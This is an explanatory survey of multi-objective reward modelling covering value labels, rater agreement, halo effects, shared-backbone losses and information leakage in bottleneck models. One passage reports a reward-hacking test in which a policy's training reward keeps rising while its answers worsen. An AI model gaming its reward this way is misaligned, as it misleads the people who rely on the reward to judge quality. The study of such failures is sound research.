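An anchor is a label that records whether one response reaches a fixed standard. Take two thresholds τ₁ < τ₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response's utility reaches them. With z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), the model gives two equations for each response, r − τ₁ = sz₁ and r − τ₂ = sz₂. Their solution is

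s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + sz₁.

Let "acceptable" be 0 and "good" be 1. A response that reaches "acceptable" 84% of the time and "good" 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. A response that reaches them 69% and 50% of the time has z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. A single threshold would give only one equation, which isn't enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

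Existing preference datasets mostly lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues created them by scoring responses with an external reward model or with DeepSeek-V4 language models and cutting the scores at two quantiles. The proof assumes that an anchor label reflects the same random utility as people's votes, but a model's score can reflect it only approximately. On RewardBench, a reward model trained with anchors on the MultiPref dataset picked the better response in 78% to 82% of cases, depending on the source of the anchors, compared with 73% for the same model without anchors. On the PPE-P benchmark, the version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

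For values, this result is only an analogy, because mean and variance are two properties of one overall reward and the anchors concern overall quality. Mixing candour into kindness changes no overall score and therefore no overall anchor label, so no number of such anchors could separate the two values. An anchor for kindness would have to record whether an answer is kind enough. Such a label would clearly help to set kindness's zero and unit, but Fang and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish how many labels a reward vector needs.

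### People and language models as raters

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets show how much work human ratings can take. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) released 37,000 samples rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using 200 raters but only one per response. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters and at least three per response, adding two more when the first three disagreed strongly. The raters agreed poorly at first, scoring 0.465 for helpfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Clearer guidelines, human review and the removal of unreliable raters and contested responses raised this to 0.791, and the final dataset excluded about half of all annotations.

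Language models label far more cheaply. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 received four answers to an instruction at once, along with a written description of each score, and had to give reasons for its ratings. To test whether the separate ratings helped, they trained one reward model on the average of the four ratings and another on a single overall rating by GPT-4. The model trained on the average predicted human preferences better on one dataset (65.2% against 62.0%) and about equally well on three others. This advantage may come from GPT-4 seeing four answers together and not from separating the aspects, since it gave the overall ratings one answer at a time.

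More labels don't always make up for lower-quality ones. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports that a small model, gemma-2b-it, did better after training on 20,000 human-rated samples from HelpSteer2 than on 240,000 GPT-rated samples from UltraFeedback. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and attributes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human raters.

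Developers chose the attributes in both datasets, but *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) takes its values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory names ten basic values that people recognise across cultures, such as security, benevolence and achievement, and divides them into 58 more concrete items. A response gets 1 on an item if it supports it, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no clear connection. Without the zero, raters would have to decide whether a recipe supports or opposes respect for tradition. GPT-4 labelled every response under five differently worded prompts, and the majority label was used. Three annotators with master's degrees in psychology then corrected the labels on which the five prompts agreed too little. On 200 responses, agreement between prompts was about 0.65 for the 58 items and 0.72 for the ten values, similar to the agreement between the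 human annotators.

Another option is to ask people which features they prefer, as well as which item. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) taught 36 participants a reward function and asked them to choose between mushrooms according to it. One group made only overall choices, a second also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and a third did both and described in words which features mattered. The training loss was an equally weighted sum of the errors on overall choices and on features. For the third group, Peng and colleagues created extra training pairs by swapping the features that a participant hadn't mentioned, assuming these were irrelevant. This group's answers produced accurate rewards from the fewest examples.

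The second group found the task harder and took longer than the first. The third group showed no significant increase in difficulty or time, although its questions included everything the second group had to answer. With only 12 people in each group, the study is too small to establish how much extra effort such questions require. Peng and colleagues also warn that swapping features is hard in text, because there is no simple way to exchange the toxicity of two answers.

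In the newest approach, *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model even names the dimensions. It lists reasons for choosing each of two options, condenses these reasons into 10 to 15 dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas, and judges many pairs on each dimension, with ties allowed. A separate Bradley–Terry fit for each dimension turns the judgements into scores, and a linear regression finds the direction in a text encoder's features that best predicts those scores.

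In experiments with 450 and 449 people, Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted choices better with these directions than with random ones, and participants' corrections improved the predictions further. But the named dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation between chatbot responses, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Because the same model names and scores each dimension, even perfectly consistent labels can differ from what people mean by the name.

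| Source | Who labels | Scale | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 people | 0 to 4 on five attributes | 21,362 responses | 3.4 raters per response on average, half of annotations discarded |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 1 to 5 on four aspects | 255,864 responses | Model calls, each covering four responses |
| Value FULCRA | GPT-4, with corrections by three people | −1, 0 or 1 on 58 items | 5,000 responses | Five model passes per response, plus corrections |
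| Feature questions | 36 people | Which option is better on each feature | 30 questions per person | $16 an hour |
| Model-named dimensions | Qwen3-32B, an open model | Higher, lower or tie | 10 to 15 dimensions in each of four domains | Model calls |

All but the last of these date from 2023 or 2024. HelpSteer2 is still in use, partly because few other datasets offer careful human ratings of several attributes. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) turns it into a test of whether a model can follow a chosen mix of attributes. Fang and colleagues trained on it in 2026 together with MultiPref, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, but they chose these datasets for their split votes on overall preference. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a language model noted which attributes a good answer to each prompt should have, and people who checked 500 items rated these notes above 4 out of 5 on average. Such notes help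 decide what matters for a prompt, but they can't ground a value score by themselves because they don't score either answer.

### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when one good impression raises a rater's judgement of everything else. Suppose each rating equals the true value score plus h times the overall score. In the patient example with h = 0.5, raters would give A, B and C candour ratings of 2.6, 0.85 and 0.6 instead of 2, 0.5 and 0. With h = 1, B and C would tie at 1.2, although C contains no candour. The ratings are then linear mixtures of the true scores, like those that overall preferences can't rule out. A model that fits the ratings perfectly learns entangled scores, and the entanglement doesn't show up in its training loss.

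Language models are susceptible too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a model's judgements of business plans shifted by 12 to 13 percentage points when an added sentence named a famous investor or entrepreneur as a backer instead of an unknown person. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds that people rank AI-generated images higher when they show more attractive faces, and that reward models trained on such rankings pick up the bias. Asking which image was more faithful produced less bias than asking which was more pleasing, so a narrow question offers some protection.

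In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.943 with correctness, up from 0.853 in the first HelpSteer, but only 0.498 with coherence, 0.181 with complexity and 0.060 with verbosity. Part of the correlation with correctness reflects a real relationship, because wrong answers are seldom helpful. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more now that nearly all responses are coherent.

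A rough calculation suggests that shared rating errors also contribute. Raters agree at about 0.79 on both helpfulness and correctness. If we treat this agreement as a correlation, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.92. With independent errors, the correlation between the two averages could not exceed 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were identical. The observed correlation is slightly higher, so the errors are probably correlated. A halo effect would explain this, but so would raters overlooking a factual mistake and therefore scoring both attributes too high.

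### Errors in one value's labels

A label can also be wrong for one value while the other labels on the same response are fine. Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026), in *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, studied a model that scores generated videos on visual quality, temporal consistency, amount of motion, match with the text prompt and factual consistency. For each training example and each dimension k, they estimated the self-influence

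S_k = g_kᵀH⁻¹g_k,

where g_k is the gradient of the loss on that dimension and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A high value means that the example pulls hard on the score for its own dimension, often because its label contradicts the rest of the data. In practice they used an approximation that avoids inverting H.

Examples with high self-influence on one dimension often had low self-influence on the others. Many also looked harmless when judged by the total loss, which sums the five errors. Of the 1% of examples with the highest self-influence on text match, 84.8% had the lowest possible label. Some of the videos showed most of what the prompt asked for, such as a knight riding through fog, and people who looked again gave them a 4 instead of a 1.

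Correcting the labels in that 1% raised the correlation between the model's text-match scores and human ratings from 0.506 to 0.516, while the other four dimensions changed by at most 0.003. Deleting the examples with the most suspicious labels on any dimension raised the average correlation from 0.683 to 0.696, whereas deleting examples by their influence on the total loss lowered it to 0.678. These gains are modest, and the measure can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a difficult video. Deleting too many examples made the results worse than the original model's. Reducing the weight of a suspicious label keeps the other four labels on the same video, and raised the average correlation to 0.694.

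### When raters mean different things

Raters may also understand the same value differently. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people answered questions about specific attributes of 23 response pairs. Agreement on the attributes ranged from 0.58 to 1 across pairs. The researchers had selected most of the pairs because language models disagreed about which response was better, so these figures don't show how common disagreement is. Raters also gave their overall preference first, which may have influenced their answers about the attributes.

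Averaging can hide such a disagreement. If half the raters think fairness means equal treatment and score a response 4, while the other half think it means treatment according to need and score it 0, the model learns a fairness score of 2, which no rater gave. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) therefore groups judgements by the outlook behind them, either by clustering raters' written reasons, by assigning judgements to categories such as Schwartz's values, or by using raters' backgrounds. For judgements about duties, clustering produced one group centred on care and compassion, another on law and preventing harm, and a third on dignity and autonomy.

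The model learns a list of numbers for each group and adds it to the features of the text, so the same text can get different scores from different outlooks. For pairwise preferences, it also learns a temperature u for each group and uses

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B))/u).

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer to 50%, which suits a group whose members often disagree. Parappan and Henao check calibration within each group: responses that the model gives a 70% chance of winning should win about 70% of the time. They summarise calibration as a slope, which should be 1. On a widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, the slope averaged 1.13 across groups for a model trained on majority labels. For their model, it averaged 1.00 and varied less between groups. Accuracy rose from 61% to 64%, but a simpler model with a separate head for each group reached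 63%.

To make these predictions, the model must know which group a judgement belongs to. When the groups are based on written reasons, it gets this information from the rater's own explanation, which a deployed reward model doesn't have for a new response. Parappan and Henao also acknowledge that groups based on limited information about raters can still contain different outlooks. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' assumption that people nearly agree on what a value means should therefore be checked for each value before a single score is trained for it.

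### Missing labels

When a label is missing, developers can leave its term out of the training loss and rely on the shared features to carry over what the model learned from other examples. Fang and colleagues found that with half of their anchor labels, their models lost little accuracy and still outperformed nearly all the alternatives. But their bound on the estimation error depends mainly on the size of the smaller of the two datasets, so a large supply of comparisons can't fully compensate for a shortage of anchor labels.

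Labels are also rarely missing at random. Wang, Dong and colleagues removed about 10% of their samples because raters disagreed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, and some of these may be responses that do well on one value and badly on another. In Value FULCRA, the labels exist, but some carry little information. Its prompts are adversarial questions, such as how much a hitman costs, so its responses often involve security and conformity but seldom hedonism or stimulation. A hedonism score trained on these data would be fitted mostly to zeros.

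## How is supervision for each value added to a shared reward model?

Developers usually add supervision for each value through the joint loss introduced earlier, with one head for the overall preference and one for each value. Because many training examples lack some of the labels, the loss for a single example includes switches:

ℓ = a₀ℓ₀ + λ₁a₁ℓ₁ + … + λₘaₘℓₘ.

Here ℓ₀ and ℓ_k are the example's losses on the overall preference and on value k, and λ_k is defined as before. The switch a_k is 1 if the example has a label for value k and 0 if it doesn't, and a₀ is defined the same way for the overall preference.

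### Three kinds of loss

The form of ℓ_k depends on the kind of label:

- a rating y of response A: (R_k(A) − y)²
- a comparison that favours B over A on value k: −log σ(R_k(B) − R_k(A))
- a level j out of J levels, such as "low" or "high": −log p_j, where p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_J))

For levels, the head has one output z for each level, and softmax, the formula for p_j, turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to one. Unlike squared error, classification doesn't assume that the steps between levels are equal, but it also ignores the order of the levels. If the true level is 5, two models that give level 5 the same probability have the same loss, even if one puts the rest on level 4 and the other puts it on level 1.

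Developers with ratings can also train on the difference between the ratings of two answers to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this with training on the ratings themselves, for a single reward. It assumes that each rating contains a part that depends on the answer, an arbitrary offset that depends only on the prompt, and noise. Taking differences removes the offset, whereas a model fitted to the ratings themselves may keep an error that more data can't remove. For linear scores, however, neither method is always better, because differences can give noisier estimates, and when the offsets are small, the added noise can outweigh the benefit of removing them.

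Switching off the loss for unlabeled values matters when developers combine datasets. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains on 569,000 examples that cover 19 attributes, but each example has labels for only some of them. The paper leaves missing attributes out of the loss, because filling the gaps with zeros would teach the model to give low scores for whatever nobody had rated. It also divides each example's loss by its number of labels, so an example with ten labels doesn't count ten times as much as an example with one.

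This division doesn't compensate for a value having few labels. If 90% of examples have a helpfulness label and 1% have an honesty label, honesty contributes roughly a ninetieth as much to the average loss as helpfulness. Developers can raise λ for honesty, but then a few examples, including any mislabeled ones, have a large effect on the shared features.

### What one pair changes

Suppose that, partway through training, the backbone represents each answer in the patient example by two features. Answer A has features (2, 1) and answer B has (1, 2). The candour head uses only the first feature and the kindness head only the second, so their coefficients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The overall head has coefficients (0.5, 0.5) and scores both answers 1.5. The rater prefers A overall and on candour, but B on kindness.

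Let p be the probability the model gave to the rater's choice in a comparison. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, pushes the winner's features by (1 − p) times the head's coefficients and the loser's features the opposite way. With every λ set to 1, the pushes on A's features are as follows.

| Label | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| A is better overall (p = 0.5) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
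| A is more candid (p = 0.73) | +0.27 | 0 |
| B is kinder (p = 0.73) | 0 | −0.27 |
| Total | +0.52 | −0.02 |

The backbone receives the total gradient, which changes its parameters and therefore the features of other responses too. Each head receives a gradient only from its own label. For instance, the overall head's coefficients move in the direction 0.5 × (1, −1), so its score depends more on the first feature and less on the second.

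In the second column, two labels almost cancel out. The vote for A pushes up A's second feature, which its kindness score depends on, and the kindness label pushes it down. Without a kindness label, the push on the second feature would be +0.25, and A's kindness score would rise relative to B's even though the kindness head hadn't changed. Setting a switch to 0 therefore stops a missing label from training a head, but the other labels can still change that head's scores.

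Freezing the backbone would prevent this, because its features could no longer change. But the heads could then use only the features the backbone had already learned.

### Separate models or shared heads

Early systems avoided the problem by training a separate network for each value. In 2023, Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Safe RLHF, a method from Peking University also from 2023, had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and trained a model on each set of judgements. Gradients don't pass between the networks, so any entanglement must come from the labels or from the way each network learns. But each network needs its own memory and computation, and a network with few labels can't learn from the others' data.

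*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* compares training a preference model and an attribute model separately with training both as heads on one backbone. Averaging the separate models' scores to choose the best of many answers from a language model gave worse picks than using the preference model alone, because the weaker attribute model made the average less reliable. The jointly trained heads did better and needed only one pass through the network.

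When several values share a backbone, the loss for one value can dominate the backbone's training. The gradient from a comparison is never larger than the head's coefficients, because 1 − p is at most 1. The gradient from a squared error is twice the error times the coefficients, so it grows with the error without limit. Converting ratings from a 0–4 scale to a 0–100 scale multiplies the squared errors by 625. A developer who did this for kindness without reducing its λ would train the backbone mainly to predict kindness.

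### SMORM: a preference head and attribute heads together

In SMORM, the jointly trained model in that comparison, the preference head is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and the attribute heads with squared error on ratings. The two losses have equal weight by default, and the preference pairs and ratings can come from different prompts and responses. For an overall score, a developer can use the preference head, the average of the attribute heads, or the average of both.

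The researchers prove a link between the two kinds of head. If r is the preference score of a response and R̄ is the average of its K attribute scores, then

R̄ ≥ c·r − ε.

The proof takes the features as given and replaces both losses with squared errors. The researchers can then solve for the best heads and write each attribute score as R_k = β_k·r + e_k, where e_k is the part that the preference score r doesn't account for. The constant c is the average of the β_k, and ε limits how much the e_k can lower the average attribute score. The theorem assumes that the features are bounded, that none of them is redundant, and that the covariances between the preference score and the attribute ratings add up to at least zero. The researchers call this last assumption positive correlation and defend it by arguing that better answers tend to be better on several attributes.

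The theorem gives only a lower bound on a response's average attribute score, so a response with a higher preference score can still have a lower average. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, responses with preference scores of 3 and 2 must have averages of at least 0.5 and 0, but their actual averages could be 0.6 and 1.5. The assumption also concerns only the total, so it holds if β is 1 for candour and −0.4 for kindness, even though kindness then tends to fall as the preference score rises. The guarantee is strongest when ε is zero, which happens only when every attribute score is a fixed multiple of the preference score, meaning the attributes are completely entangled.

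A second theorem states that, given enough data, training both kinds of head together gives more accurate scores than training either kind alone. The idea is that the additional labels narrow down the parameters of the shared backbone. This requires that one setting of the backbone suits all the heads, which is doubtful when a small network has too little capacity for all the values.

The main experiments combined 400,000 preference pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection with UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings, or 40,000 pairs with HelpSteer2's human ratings. The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench, with the average of the attribute heads as the score.

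| Backbone and data | Preference head alone | Preference head, joint | Attribute heads alone | Attribute heads, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral-7B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

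The figures for the preference head alone come from an earlier paper, so differences in training could account for part of that gain. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, joint training improved the attribute heads by 2.3 to 12.4 points. But on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the attribute heads got slightly worse with the larger preference set.

In a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter backbone, the researchers made the preference pairs from the attribute ratings, so the pairs added no new human judgements. Joint training still raised the attribute heads' scores from 51.3% to 56.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 50.0% to 56.3% on UltraFeedback, which means extra human judgements can't be the only source of the benefit.

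They also tested for reward hacking, in which a language model earns a rising reward while its answers get worse. They trained Gemma-2B against each reward model and scored its answers with a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as correct. With an ordinary reward model trained on Unified-Feedback, the larger model's scores rose and then fell while the training reward kept rising. With SMORM, the larger model's scores rose throughout training. GPT-4o preferred the SMORM-trained model's answers to those of the model trained on the ordinary reward in 71% to 76% of comparisons. SMORM's preference head worked about as well alone as with the attribute heads, so the attribute ratings had helped mainly by improving the features the heads share.

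The balance between the losses did not need careful tuning. The researchers tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the attribute loss. At 0.1 and 1, both the attribute heads and the preference head did better than separate models. At 0.01, the attribute heads did slightly worse than a separate attribute model, and at 10, the preference head did slightly worse than a separate preference model.

### Does better accuracy show that the attributes are separate?

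The benchmarks don't show whether each head learned its own attribute, because they test the average of the attribute scores against an overall judgement. In the first row of the table, attribute heads that all copied the preference head would have scored 72.8%, while the real ones scored 63.6%. With Mistral-7B, the attribute average does slightly better than the preference head, so copying can't fully explain that result. But the paper reports no accuracy for individual attributes.

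They do report how much higher each head scores the better response than the worse one on RM-Bench. The better response is the more detailed one in the easy pairs and the more concise one in the hard pairs, while both responses have a similar style in the normal pairs. Each cell gives the average lead first for a separately trained attribute model and then for SMORM.

| Pairs | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
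|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.11, 0.57 | −0.32, 0.43 | 0.41, 0.34 | 0.90, 0.26 | 0.05, −0.30 |
| Normal | 0.08, 0.43 | 0.00, 0.43 | 0.07, 0.29 | 0.17, −0.02 | 0.00, 0.01 |
| Hard | 0.26, 0.28 | 0.32, 0.44 | −0.28, 0.25 | −0.56, −0.30 | 0.05, 0.33 |

Some of this looks like better separation. The two responses in a normal pair should have similar complexity scores, and joint training reduced the variance of the difference between their scores from 1.29 to 0.11. Before joint training, the complexity head's output evidently depended on things other than complexity.

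Other entries are harder to interpret. With separate training, the helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads often favoured different responses, while in SMORM all three favour the better response in every row. These heads may have become more accurate or moved towards the preference head. RM-Bench records which response is better but not which is more coherent, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. The verbosity scores are even stranger, since SMORM gives the concise responses higher verbosity scores on average. Either the head learned verbosity backwards, or the researchers counted verbosity as a penalty and reversed its sign.

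Another of their tests is circular because it used SMORM's own attribute heads to score answers during reinforcement learning. Only the complexity and verbosity scores rose when the language model was trained against an ordinary reward model, while all five attribute scores rose when it was trained against SMORM's preference head. But the preference head and the attribute heads share a backbone, so a feature that wrongly raises the preference score can also raise the attribute scores.

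### Wins, losses and ties as an input

Jang and colleagues put the value labels in the model's input instead of giving each value a head. Their method trains an image generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The implied reward of an image is

r(image, v) = β log [p(image given prompt and v) / p_ref(image given prompt)],

where p is the probability under the generator in training, p_ref is the probability under the original generator, and β is a scaling constant. The vector v records how one image compares with the other on each dimension, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The generator receives it as words, such as "win tie".

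In the patient example, the vector for A against B would be (1, −1) for candour and kindness. Multiplying each value's contribution by its entry changes A's overall lead from 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, so the kindness part now adds to the total instead of reducing it. The method also trains on the same pair with A and B swapped and the vector reversed to (−1, 1). A generator that ignored the vector couldn't fit both versions.

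Jang and colleagues argue that the best generator under this loss would have a reward of w₁v₁r₁ + … + w_Dv_Dr_D, from which each dimension's reward could be recovered. The labels don't quite support this, because a win shows the direction of a difference but not its size. For pairs with the vector (1, −1), any positive weights on the two rewards would rank the images correctly.

Summing the dimensions in one loss also slows learning on hard dimensions once the easy ones are learned. The gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(z), where z is the winning image's implied lead summed over all dimensions. If the generator has learned aesthetics well enough to give z = 4 but has learned nothing about matching the prompt, this factor is 0.018, whereas it would be 0.5 if the loss covered only prompt matching. The generator therefore learns to match the prompt about 28 times more slowly. Separate losses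 for each head avoid this problem because each has its own logistic function, but their gradients can still conflict in the shared backbone.

The remedy is reward dropout, which sets random entries of the vector to 0 during training. Without dropout, the images beat the original generator's on aesthetics in 96.0% of cases, but on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, in only 49.2%. With dropout, the figures were 91.8% and 57.6%. Dropout also has a benefit for separability. When it sets the entry for kindness to 0, the vector (1, 0) covers every pair that the first response wins on candour, whatever the result on kindness, so the model in effect gets a comparison on candour alone.

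For the main test, Jang and colleagues used about 180,000 pairs from a set of a million human choices between images. Four existing scoring models, including CLIP, supplied the labels for the other dimensions. On the dataset's test prompts, their method's images beat the original generator's 81.5% of the time, averaged over six measures, compared with 66.7% for the standard method trained on the full dataset. On the two measures that had not supplied training labels, their method scored 82.9% and 76.8%, against 64.4% and 67.3% for the standard method. Standard training on pairs without conflicts averaged 78.7%, so avoiding conflicts brought most of the improvement.

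The conflict pairs give better evidence about separation. When human choice and aesthetics favoured different images, the rate at which the standard method's implied reward picked the more aesthetic image fell to about 35%. The new method avoided this decline. Users can also set only one dimension to "win" when they generate images. Doing so for aesthetics raised its win rate from 91.8% to 95.8%. Doing so for CLIP, which measures how well an image matches the prompt, raised its win rate only from 57.6% to 59.0%. Setting only HPSv2, a measure of general quality, to "win" also gave 59.0% on CLIP, so the control for prompt matching is not very specific.

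### Classification heads

In *MOSLIM*, Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025) use separate classification heads for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The levels for helpfulness and honesty come from UltraFeedback ratings, and the two levels for harmlessness come from the UltraSafety dataset. They trained backbones with 7, 57 and 72 billion parameters and varied the number of levels for helpfulness and honesty.

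| Levels for helpfulness and honesty | Correct level, 7 billion parameters | Correct level, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 96% |
| 2 | 66% | 72% |
| 3 | 47% | 55% |
| 5 | 29% | 38% |

The first row is not very informative because, with only one level, there is nothing to grade on helpfulness or honesty. With five levels, even the largest model is usually wrong, although exact accuracy does not distinguish near misses from large errors.

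The combined loss, as Zhang and colleagues write it, also mixes the values together. Each head's own cross-entropy loss keeps them apart, but the combined formula adds the exponentials of all the heads' outputs for a level before taking the logarithm. If the label is level 2 for honesty, a higher output for level 2 from the helpfulness head would lower the loss too. A program that followed this formula literally would lose part of the grounding signal, while adding up the separate losses would preserve it.

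To train a language model, they put the desired values and levels in the prompt. For each requested value, they take the head's output for the requested level, subtract its running average and divide by its standard deviation. The reward is based on the average of these normalized outputs, so a value doesn't dominate just because its head produces larger numbers. This normalization corrects the scale only after the reward model has been trained, and it doesn't address competition inside the reward model's backbone.

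With five levels, the resulting language model scored 3.14 for helpfulness, 3.01 for honesty and 0.76 for harmlessness on three external benchmarks. A model trained with three separate reward models scored 2.00, 2.45 and 0.69. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a backbone, because only the first model could follow levels given in the prompt. In another test, raising the requested helpfulness from 1 to 5 raised measured helpfulness from 2.5 to 3.8. So the reward model's labels can steer a language model in the right direction even when they are often wrong.

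### Nineteen attributes on a frozen backbone

Wang and colleagues keep the backbone frozen and train only a small diffusion model on top of it. The model starts with 19 random numbers and removes noise in ten steps, guided by the backbone's features, to produce a score for each attribute. Starting from other random numbers gives other plausible scores, which can form several clusters when raters disagree. In training, the model receives ratings with added noise and learns to predict that noise, and the loss includes only the attributes that have labels.

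No attribute can distort the backbone here, but the small network still processes all 19 scores together, so the attributes can influence each other within it. The method also needs repeated sampling, since accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench v2 was 56.5% with one sample and 65.6% when 32 samples were averaged.

The model averaged 66.2 over six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, which used the same training collection. More than half of that advantage came from one benchmark, RMB, and ArmoRM scored slightly higher on RewardBench v2. A version trained only on preference pairs, with one output instead of 19, averaged 65.8. Wang and colleagues averaged the 19 attributes into one score for the benchmarks, so these results, like SMORM's, don't show whether each attribute follows its own labels.

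They come closer to testing that with responses that several people had rated. For helpfulness, the model's samples matched the spread of human ratings better than the dataset's overall distribution of ratings did, on all three measures of distance. For correctness, the model did better on one measure and worse on the other two. Even a good match on both would be weak evidence of separation, because helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 are so closely correlated that a model could do well by giving both nearly the same score.

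## What changes when the overall score is computed only from the value scores?

In SMORM, the preference head takes the backbone's features as input, so its overall score doesn't have to agree with the attribute scores. A bottleneck model instead scores a response on each named value first and then computes the overall score from those scores alone, usually as the weighted sum w·R. The idea comes from concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predict the species from those concepts.

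When the overall score is computed only from the value scores, correcting one of them also changes the overall score. Suppose a reviewer raises answer B's kindness score in the patient example from 1 to 2. In a bottleneck with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B's overall score rises from 0.7 to 1.1. With a separate overall head, B's overall score stays the same.

But a bottleneck doesn't ensure that the scores match their names. The mixed "kindness" score that ranked the blunt answer above the gentle one was also part of a weighted sum that gave every overall score, so a model with a bottleneck could use it and still get every overall score right. Labels for each value are still necessary, and even with them the scores can encode other information.

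### How other information leaks into a value score

Suppose raters also care about accuracy, which has no score in the model. Answer A contains a small mistake and B doesn't, which reduces A's true overall lead by 0.3 points, from 0.5 to 0.2. With correct scores for candour and kindness, the bottleneck can only predict a lead of 0.5. But it can fit the votes by raising B's candour score from 0.5 to 1, which adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B's overall score. A still has the higher candour score, so checking which answer the model rates as more candid wouldn't reveal the change. This is an example of leakage, in which a value score carries extra information because that information helps predict the overall preference.

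Training on both kinds of label at once encourages leakage. At the correct candour score, the loss on the candour labels is at its minimum, so a small shift in the score barely increases that loss. The loss on the overall votes isn't at its minimum there, so the same shift reduces it in proportion to the shift's size. The total loss is therefore lowest when some accuracy has leaked into the candour scores. Raising λ for candour makes the leak smaller but doesn't remove it.

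Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with artificial data in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They generated three independent numbers and trained a bottleneck model to predict whether at least two were positive, with concept labels for only two of the numbers. A classifier that received the true labels for those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The bottleneck model reached 0.999, which it could do only by passing on information about the third number. Each of its two concept scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare output without a label didn't help, because the model didn't reliably encode the missing concept there.

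Leakage also occurs when developers train the concept scores first and the final prediction afterwards. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to detect fours and fives on images of handwritten digits that included neither. A second network then used the two predicted probabilities to tell odd digits from even ones. It was right 69% of the time, although the true concept labels were the same for every image and so could give only 50%. The probabilities depend on how closely an image resembles a four or a five, so they contain some information about which digit it shows. Value scores in a reward model are also graded numbers, so they can leak in the same way.

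Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gives formal definitions in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Let C_k be the true label for concept k, Ĉ_k the model's representation of it, Y the final label, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another.

- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉ_k; C_j) > I(C_k; C_j)
- Leakage about the task: I(Ĉ_k; Y) > I(C_k; Y)

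The comparison with the true labels matters because values can be correlated in reality. If candid answers tend to be less kind, even a correct candour score carries some information about kindness. The score leaks only if it carries more information about kindness than the true candour label does.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage doesn't directly reduce a model's performance. Finding it therefore takes a dedicated test, such as predicting the final label from only the least relevant concepts.

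### When the list of values is incomplete

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, which makes a strict bottleneck less accurate. When recognising bird species with only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled outputs identified 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost as accurate (an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.939 for the strict bottleneck).

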